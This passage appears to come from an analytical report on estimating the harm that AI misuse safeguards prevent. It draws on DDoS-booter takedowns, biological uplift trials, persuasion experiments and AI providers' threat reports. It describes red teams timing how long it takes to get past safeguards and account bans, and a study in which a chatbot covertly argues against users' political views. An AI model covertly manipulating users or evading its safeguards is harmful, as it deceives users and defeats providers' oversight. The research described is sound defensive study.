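The last column multiplies the fall by its duration, which gives a rough measure of harm prevented if all attacks are equally severe. By this measure, the FBI's action prevented about three weeks' worth of attacks, a real but limited benefit.

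Some customers moved to the surviving booters. One ended up with about 60% of the market, while some smaller ones could not handle the influx. Total attacks still fell for weeks, so the customers cannot all have switched immediately and launched as many attacks as before.

Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the level their model predicted, and then matched them to known events, so something else may have caused some of the drops. Differences between countries make it more believable that the events were the cause. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the US and several European countries but not in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, which the researchers attributed to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation, and any total of the takedown's effects should include that rise.

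*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied the same FBI action using traffic data from internet companies. It too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon back at a new address. Its estimate was smaller, which Collier and colleagues suggest may be because Kopp's team modelled only October 2018 to January 2019 and so ignored seasonal changes. Estimates of one event's effect can therefore differ because researchers make different assumptions about what would have happened without it.

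*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a later, larger operation that seized domains in two waves, 49 in December 2022 and 13 in May 2023. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, typically within two days. The new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

Visits to booter sites fell sharply after the first wave of takedowns, but the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks. The first wave may not have caused all of the drop that followed it, because attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four datasets showed a significant dip the year before, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues think that new booters may have taken over the business, or that customers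 may have found other ways to attack.

The gap between visits and attacks closely resembles the gap between a provider's records and the harm it prevents. Traffic to the blocked service stayed low after the harm had returned. The seized sites also received orders from customers' software that had not detected the closure. One surge of around 500 orders a day, lasting about six weeks, came mainly from a single customer's key, so a simple count of blocked orders would have made one customer look like many.

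The best evidence on deterrence comes from an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had risen steadily in 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on targets in the United States, where the adverts did not appear, rose faster than before. The comparison between the two countries is stronger evidence than a before-and-after change in Britain alone would be. The effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

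Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a common belief among newcomers that buying an attack was harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that ordinary fear of arrest kept people away. The people who stayed away never placed an order, so a count of blocked orders would not include them.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

The argument that some people will give up applies best to casual users. According to the Center, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, whether they know an alternative and how easily they can reach it. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a nasty message on a whim may well drop the idea after a refusal. Scammers are less likely to give up, since the Center expects people who offend for money to look for other ways to earn it.

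Offenders can move elsewhere more easily online. A burglar has to learn the layout of an unfamiliar street, but a scammer can paste a blocked request into a second chatbot and will probably get an equally good phishing email. Switching models is harder when the task needs an ability that only a few models have, or when the attacker has built a lot of software around one of them. A safeguard on a leading model should therefore prevent a larger share of the harm from difficult tasks than from easy ones.

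The effect of a ban also depends on how many alternatives disappear at once. One provider's ban looks more like the Webstresser takedown than the FBI's action against many booters, so a short interruption seems more likely. Several providers acting together might achieve more. But no police force can seize every copy of an open-weight model, and other useful tools are public too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that freely available programs such as PentAGI reproduce much of the automation that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025.

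A blocked user may not need a replacement model, because a chatbot often supplies only part of an operation. The Wrong Number scammers, for example, could presumably have kept sending their stock opening messages after a ban, and at least one operation is known to have gone ahead after a model refused to help. Booter customers rarely had this form of displacement open to them, because a booter carries out the whole attack.

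The biggest obstacle to applying the booter studies to AI misuse is the lack of comparable data. Researchers could estimate the effect of closing a booter because honeypots counted attacks wherever they came from. Nobody has a similar weekly count of AI-assisted scams, and victims usually cannot tell whether a model wrote the message. The booter studies show that it is unsafe to assume either that all misuse will move elsewhere or that a reduction will last, but they do not provide the percentage an AI provider would need to calculate how much harm it prevented.

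### Rare disasters and clean records

Researchers can at least study many scams. The most serious misuse providers worry about, such as a biological weapons attack, may not have happened. A provider might then cite the absence of such misuse as evidence that its safeguards work.

Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a dangerous side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the "rule of three" they use. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. With 300 patients and no cases, the true risk could still be as high as 1%.

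The same rule works for events over time. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the Poisson distribution when researchers count patient-years instead of patients. If disasters happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λT). This chance is 5% when λT ≈ 3, so after three years without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one a year.

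One disaster a year is an upper limit, not a forecast. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. Three years without a disaster are consistent with many rates. The chance of such a record is 5% if the true rate is one disaster a year, 74% if it is one in ten years, and 97% if it is one in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, the record multiplies the odds of the hundred-year rate over the ten-year rate by only about 1.3. Lowering the upper limit to one disaster in a hundred years would take about 300 years without one.

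It is even harder to tell whether a safeguard prevented a rare disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a safeguard cuts its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard prevents an expected $100 million of harm a year, hundreds of times more than the best case in the scam table. But the chance of three years without a disaster is 97% with the safeguard and 94% without it, so the record would almost always look the same whether or not the safeguard worked.

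All this assumes that somebody would notice the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many people it followed, and for how long. A biological attack would be hard to miss, but investigators might not discover that a model had played a part in it. If they would discover this only half the time, three years without a known case are compatible with up to two such attacks a year.

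The rate also has to stay constant, but AI models change every few months. If only the last six months resemble the present, finding no cases in that time gives an upper limit of six a year. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and says the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. Even if both models had been available for all nine months, that result would be compatible with up to four detectable operations a year. The attackers in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Some may have chosen those models because of the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, in which case the lack of cases on those two partly reflects displacement to Anthropic's other models.

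## What controlled experiments can show

A provider's records have no comparison group, but researchers can create one by setting people a task and controlling which tools they may use. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) places such experiments in the second of three stages for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system. In the first, plausibility, testers try to get the system to do something harmful at least once. In the second, performance, researchers measure how well the system does it and whether it beats the methods wrongdoers already have. Evidence for the third, observed use, comes from providers' monitoring, journalists' investigations and databases of incidents.

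A success at the plausibility stage may mean little in practice. A model might write one convincing propaganda article and still be useless to a propagandist whose staff write better ones. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a better prompt or an extra tool may reveal an ability the testers missed. Performance experiments give better evidence of the difference a model makes, because they can compare people who have the model with people who don't.

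### How an uplift trial works

The main experiment of this kind is the uplift trial. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the other means they have. Researchers randomly choose which participants may use the model. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. If participants chose for themselves, the most skilled might all choose the model, and researchers couldn't separate their ability from the model's help. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model if the difference is larger than chance would likely produce.

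Instead of attempting a real attack, participants write a plan that no one will carry out, or do harmless work that needs similar skills.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity the study estimates. Two effects with the same ratio can differ greatly in absolute size. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5% on one task and from 15% to 75% on another, both are fivefold increases, but the model adds four successes per 100 attempts on the first task and 60 on the second. Prevented harm depends on the difference between two probabilities, so a ratio alone is not enough to calculate it.

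### Trials of planning

Early trials found little benefit from access to a language model. In 2024 the research institute RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some using a language model and the web and others only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates such studies, reports a sample of 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students, found slightly higher scores with GPT-4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

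Anthropic's 2025 trial had different results. It is described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported the uplift, the ratio of a group's average score to the control group's, as 1.70 for Sonnet and 2.53 for Opus. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

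The ratio is uncertain because the groups were so small. Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the Opus score stayed at 63%, the uplift would be 1.7 times with the control average at the top of that range and 5.3 times with it at the bottom.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times, or a gain of 80 points, would add significant risk. This trial could not have reached either upper limit, because a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's average and 75 points above it. Anthropic relied on the lower limit instead. It judged the measured uplift of 2.53 times close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with them.

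In April 2026 Anthropic reported a harder trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic also warns in the system card that how measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on factors that remain hard to quantify, such as practical laboratory skill and access to materials.

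### A trial in a real laboratory

A written plan can score well and still fail when its author tries to carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an early attempt to test this, a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures with or without Claude. The pilot found no uplift, partly because even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well.

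The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the practical work of producing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

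The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Too few people finished for this to prove that the models didn't help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models greatly reducing the success rate, more than doubling it, or anything in between. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without the models and 27% with them. Both percentages now look much too high, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the interval. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

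Other results pointed to a modest benefit. People with the models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of them reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. Participants with the models found them less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

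Computer-based tasks have produced much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this result with the laboratory trial's and suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the two studies also had different participants and measured different things, and it is easier to get more questions right than to complete a chain of tasks in which one mistake can spoil the rest.

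These figures also go out of date quickly. The laboratory participants used the models of mid-2025, and for most of the trial the newest were Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. In an outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that by September 2026 Anthropic was already treating several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. MCNAIR urged the company to run more evaluations with human participants.

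### Compared with what?

Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the easiest alternative for most people to reach. For Mythos Preview, it set the baseline at the tools available in 2023, before models became much more capable. This baseline is sensible for measuring how much AI has added in total, but less suitable for estimating what one company's safeguard prevents, because a person whom Claude refuses in 2026 can use other tools released since then.

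Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a baseline closer to that person's situation. To estimate what releasing Beam would add to the existing risk, the company compared novices using Beam with others using a rival model, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but the sample was small, one result was an outlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Poor plans in both groups might support that conclusion, but a comparison between two models cannot establish it, because both could be better or worse than the internet alone.

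*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for common standards that would make such choices explicit. It criticises company studies for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. Companies have also run few such studies. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with an uplift trial.

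Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to include people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only condition shows whether the human contributes anything. In the Mythos Preview trial, five runs of the model alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by biologists who used it. The samples are too small to rank the two, but the biologists may have added little.

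The proposed main measure is the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance. If unassisted people score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. The warning could easily be false in a small trial. If the true success rate for unassisted people were 5%, a control group of ten would have no successes about 60% of the time.

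Their statistical advice is more persuasive. They ask for samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, because in safety research missing a real effect can be worse than reporting a false one, the error researchers usually worry about most. They also want anyone who reports "no effect" to show that the true effect lies within limits set in advance. The laboratory trial, though large, had well under a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

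Vaccaro and colleagues suggest two ways to get more from limited data. The first is to check whether performance on a harmless substitute task predicts performance on similar tasks before using it to draw conclusions about a dangerous one. The second is to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and to run a human trial only when the prediction is worrying. The second method would save months of work, but it depends on a stable relationship between a model's test scores and how much it helps real people. Hong and colleagues found that models with excellent biology scores gave novices little help with laboratory work.

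### Persuasion, where researchers can measure the result

Biological trials have to stop well before any harm, but in persuasion experiments researchers can observe whether the model's words lead someone to give money or change their mind.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversations affected real donations. Its 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and had a text conversation, then could donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and some to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

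The comparison with canvassers is useful because a campaign without AI would probably employ people. Related experiments by the same team suggest that AI's advantage comes largely from supplying more claims. AI beat elite debaters at changing political attitudes, but when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

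The effects faded. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Among people whose political attitudes the researchers measured again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and received a persuasive conversation. Outside a study, a persuader first has to draw people into one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other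 two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had chosen an issue related to everyday worries about money and work and had added prompts to the service to encourage such conversations.

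Limited reach explains only part of why the covert conversations had a smaller effect than the open one. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had responded as strongly as people did to the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. The actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. The rest of the gap is presumably because a passing remark has less effect than a full conversation. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

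The imagined wrongdoer in this experiment is the company that runs the chatbot, but the same problem arises when a user is the persuader. A romance scammer with a persuasive script still needs strangers to reply, and an experiment that supplies the audience measures only what happens after someone has replied.

### From tests of safeguards to an estimate of risk

The risk model by Clymer and colleagues combines test results with factors that an experiment leaves out. In the model, safeguards work by delaying attackers. The model is part of an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The example concerns a hypothetical developer and considers only novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

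The developer starts by testing its safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. The developer then pays a red team, a group of people who try to break its defences, to get answers to these requests. Graders mark each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A curve then shows how many requests each tester completed in a given time.

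Real account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The developer then combines the curves, extends them beyond the test period and uses them to work out how much the safeguards would delay a real attacker.

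The delay is one of several inputs to the estimate of risk:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Expert estimate |
| Time people are willing to spend on an attempt | Expert estimate |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without the AI assistant | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert estimate, based partly on tests of the model |
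| Number of harmful requests a novice makes in a given time | Expert estimate, based partly on tests of the model |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurement, with adjustments and extrapolation |

Only the last row is mainly a measurement, and it too requires judgement. The specialists' requests must resemble real attackers' requests, and the testers must be at least as capable as the novices they represent. The testers also cannot break the law to open new accounts, so experts must account for the illegal methods attackers might use.

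The guessed inputs can easily add far more uncertainty to an estimate of prevented harm than the measured one does. Suppose experts expect five attempts a year and $1 billion of damage from each success, and safeguards cut the average chance of success from 2% to 1%. The harm prevented is 5 × 1% × $1 billion, or $50 million a year. If the true number of attempts could be anywhere from one every two years to 50 a year, the harm prevented could range from $5 million to $500 million a year. More red-teaming would improve the estimate of the one-point reduction but would not narrow that hundredfold range.

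Uplift trials could replace some of the guesses. In a laboratory trial, the control group gives evidence about the chance of success without AI, and the assisted group gives evidence about the chance with an unprotected model. This is worth doing because forecasts can be far off. In Active Site's trial, about a fifth as many people succeeded with the models as forecasters had expected. There is no similar check on experts' estimates of how many people will attempt an attack.

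A safety case is meant to give the developer confidence that risk is below a limit, not to measure how much harm was prevented, so Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions that raise the risk estimate. Assuming ten times too many attempts may be prudent for that purpose, but it makes the safeguards appear to prevent ten times as much harm as they do.

The method works best for slow, difficult projects because it relies on the attacker needing many answers over weeks or months. Each obstacle then adds to the delay, and the developer has time to repair a safeguard that fails. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when an attacker can do significant harm with a few requests. For example, a ten-minute delay may make little difference to a scammer who needs only one good message.

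### From volunteers to real attackers

A trial differs from a real attempt in ways that can bias the results in both directions. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and nothing to hide, whereas an attacker would have to find the materials and avoid attention. But the participants could use the models only during their four-hour sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could work every night for a year. Nobody knows which differences matter more, so there is no standard way to adjust the results for them.

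An average can also hide the effect on the people who pose the greatest risk. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. The risk of a very serious attack may depend on a few unusually able or persistent people, and Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should focus on the greatest help a model gives to determined wrongdoers. Measuring the effect on such a small group would require a far larger trial or very different recruitment.

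Trials cannot show how many people will attempt misuse, because the researchers decide how many take part. A model might increase the number who attempt it by making a daunting project look manageable. In the laboratory trial, people with the models were more likely to start the tasks, which fits this idea. But they had all already signed up and were earning an hourly wage, so their choice was very different from deciding whether to commit a crime.

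Most of these trials also reveal little about how well safeguards work, because the researchers removed some or all of them. The trials can estimate how much dangerous help a model could give, which is the most that its safeguards could withhold. Measuring how much they do withhold requires another group that uses the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic seems to have run such a trial in 2024, with 30 experts in three groups and versions of Claude 3 with and without refusal training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that the trial found no significant uplift, so there was no clear help for the safeguards to withhold.

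A better test of displacement would give one group a protected model and let its members switch to any other tool when the model refused. Researchers could then measure how much of the refused help participants got elsewhere and how long it took. They still would not learn how many real users would look elsewhere, because participants paid to finish the task have an extra reason to keep looking after a refusal.

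## What providers' investigations reveal about results

Experiments with volunteers involve no real victims, so outsiders who want evidence about real misuse depend heavily on the threat reports that AI companies publish about accounts they have banned. Investigators try to trace an operation from the chat to its effects in the world, and they usually state where they could no longer follow it. How far they get depends largely on what the operators happened to post in public or type into the chat.

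### How investigators link an account to the outside world

The simplest method is to search the public internet for text that the model wrote. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes a case called "Fish Food", in which a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, supplied the network with content. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. X's view counts for the six ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

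The same model wrote all six tweets from the same prompt, so AI probably had little to do with the gap in their popularity. The account that posted the most popular tweet had more than 600,000 followers, while the one that posted the least popular had 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and their wording differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference. If ChatGPT had refused the prompt, the network would have lost some help with drafting but kept its audience.

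A text search cannot reach private messages, and it fails if somebody has thoroughly rewritten the text. Light editing is less of an obstacle. In a case called "No Bell", somebody removed the em-dashes from an article before a Ghanaian news website published it, apparently to hide that a model had written it. This garbled the text, but investigators still recognised it. Even a perfect match does not show the whole route from the model to publication. OpenAI could not determine how the Fish Food tweets got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them, and those accounts sometimes posted material that its models had not written.

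Account details can also link activity on a platform to attacks outside it. OpenAI (2025) connected a group of ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. This is better evidence of an attack than a draft in a chat log, although it does not establish that ChatGPT wrote the messages.

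Tips from other companies can start an investigation. The No Bell investigation began with a lead from Meta, which had found Facebook Pages posing as news outlets in several African countries. Meta could see the Pages and their followers, while OpenAI could see a user writing posts for them and pasting in Russian-language instructions from a manager. The largest Page OpenAI described had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it. The operation did better with long articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". Investigators found the name on 53 articles online but could not find the supposed academic in Norwegian university records.

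Operators also share information about their results when they ask the model to polish a report for a superior, translate a manager's instructions or tidy up a spreadsheet. In a Chinese case called "Sneer Review", OpenAI found what seemed to be internal performance reviews. Such documents can describe staff, budgets and private approaches that no internet search would find. But the people who write them are usually trying to impress someone, and the provider often has no way to check what they wrote.

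### Victims and income in scam cases

Investigators rely more on operators' own documents to learn the results of scams than of propaganda, because scam victims pay in private. OpenAI describes a romance scam, "Date Bait", that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. Social media adverts for a fake dating service led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers invented a final fee, which they called the "kill", when they judged that a victim had little money left.

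The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their business. They had it analyse financial accounts and write daily reports that listed each target, the staff assigned to him and how much money they expected to take from him. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

From these inputs, OpenAI concluded that the network may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. It could not verify either figure. A kill value is a forecast of what someone might pay, and a person who is talking to a scammer has not necessarily lost anything. OpenAI also wrote in the case study that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, which is a stronger claim than its evidence about targets supports. Reported amounts can also be wrong. OpenAI converted the 20.5 million rupiah demanded in one letter to $12,000, but at the exchange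 rate in early 2026 it was about $1,200.

In "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings, and this outside evidence makes it far more credible that the scam reached real people. The warnings do not establish how much those people lost, and OpenAI could not verify the scammers' suggestion that individual victims had paid thousands of dollars.

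In some cases, investigators cannot even establish whether a user sent a message. Users probably based in China drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to take paid consulting work, apparently to recruit sources. OpenAI found no evidence of a reply and could not tell whether anyone had sent the invitations. A count of disrupted operations would include both this operation and Date Bait.

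### The operation against Sanae Takaichi

Investigators very rarely learn what a user did after a refusal. The best example in OpenAI's February 2026 report is an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

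In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about her;
- attack her position on immigration, partly through emails to politicians from fake foreign residents;
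- stir up complaints about the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right sympathies;
- direct anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China;
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests. About two weeks later, the user came back with a status report on the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. It claimed that the operation had approached Japanese influencers and launched a set of hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

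The hashtag was unusual enough for investigators to search for, and they found small numbers of posts using it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October. Some carried cartoons accusing Takaichi of far-right links or complaining about the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming. One Pixiv account posted five cartoons, all on 27 October, and labelled four of them as AI-generated. None of the material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. In November, a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same cartoons. A YouTube channel put both versions on copies of the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their wording.

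Very few people seem to have seen the campaign's content. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views by 28 November. The posts on X typically had no engagement, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. Investigators may have missed some of the campaign, because the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

The evidence that the campaign went ahead is strong. The status report matched the rejected plan, and the rare hashtag appeared in public at about the right time. This is a clear case of displacement, which AI providers seldom see.

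It is less clear what, if anything, replaced ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned teams experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm those reports. Somebody appears to have used an image generator to make the cartoons. The operators may also have finished the plan without any AI, since the user had already supplied its outline.

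The refusal evidently did not stop the campaign, but it may have delayed the launch by some days or left the operators with a worse plan. A good language model might have caught mistakes like the clumsy first hashtag. But the campaign might have reached just as few viewers with ChatGPT's full help, in which case there was almost no harm for the refusal to prevent.

A provider cannot estimate a displacement rate from one case. Suppose a model refuses 100 operators and 90 carry on without it. If two of the 90 later return with a status report, the provider learns of two displaced operations. It would learn of the same two if only ten had carried on and 90 had given up. People who abandon a campaign have no progress to report, so a provider that relied on returning users would find displacement nearly every time it learned an outcome.

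OpenAI would probably never have seen the status report if it had banned the user at the moment of the refusal. An immediate ban may be the right response, but it removes one of the few ways a provider can learn the result. Leaving the account open also has a drawback, because the user can keep getting help, which in this case included editing the operation's paperwork.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI usually summarises the reach of an influence operation with the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, now a principal investigator at OpenAI, designed it and published it through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. "Breakout" means that a message has spread from the accounts that planted it to people who have nothing to do with the operation. The scale has six categories:

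1. The operation stays on one platform and does not break out.
2. It uses several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out to new communities on a single platform.
3. It breaks out to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry its message.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

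Three sets of ratings from 2026 cover most of this range. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) contains the lowest. It describes two Chinese campaigns, one blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and the other attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's text gives a Category 1 rating, while CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns. Most of the posts received little or no visible engagement.

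In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed an operation at the lower end of Category 3. Accounts in Russia were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its social media posts attracted few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* followed in October and covered one Iranian and one Russian case. The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists to offer news websites articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles at about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also posted batches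 of social media comments, which attracted little attention. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was the first that OpenAI had rated Category 5. It ran the Social Research Center, a front organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also circulated fake documents and recordings to damage Ukraine's reputation and interfere in local politics. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to warn that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

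| Report | Operation | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | 1, or 1 and 2 according to CyberScoop | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Lower end of 3 | Few views of posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles | 4 | Nearly 100 articles at about a dozen outlets |
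| October 2026 | Iranian comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | 5 | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials |

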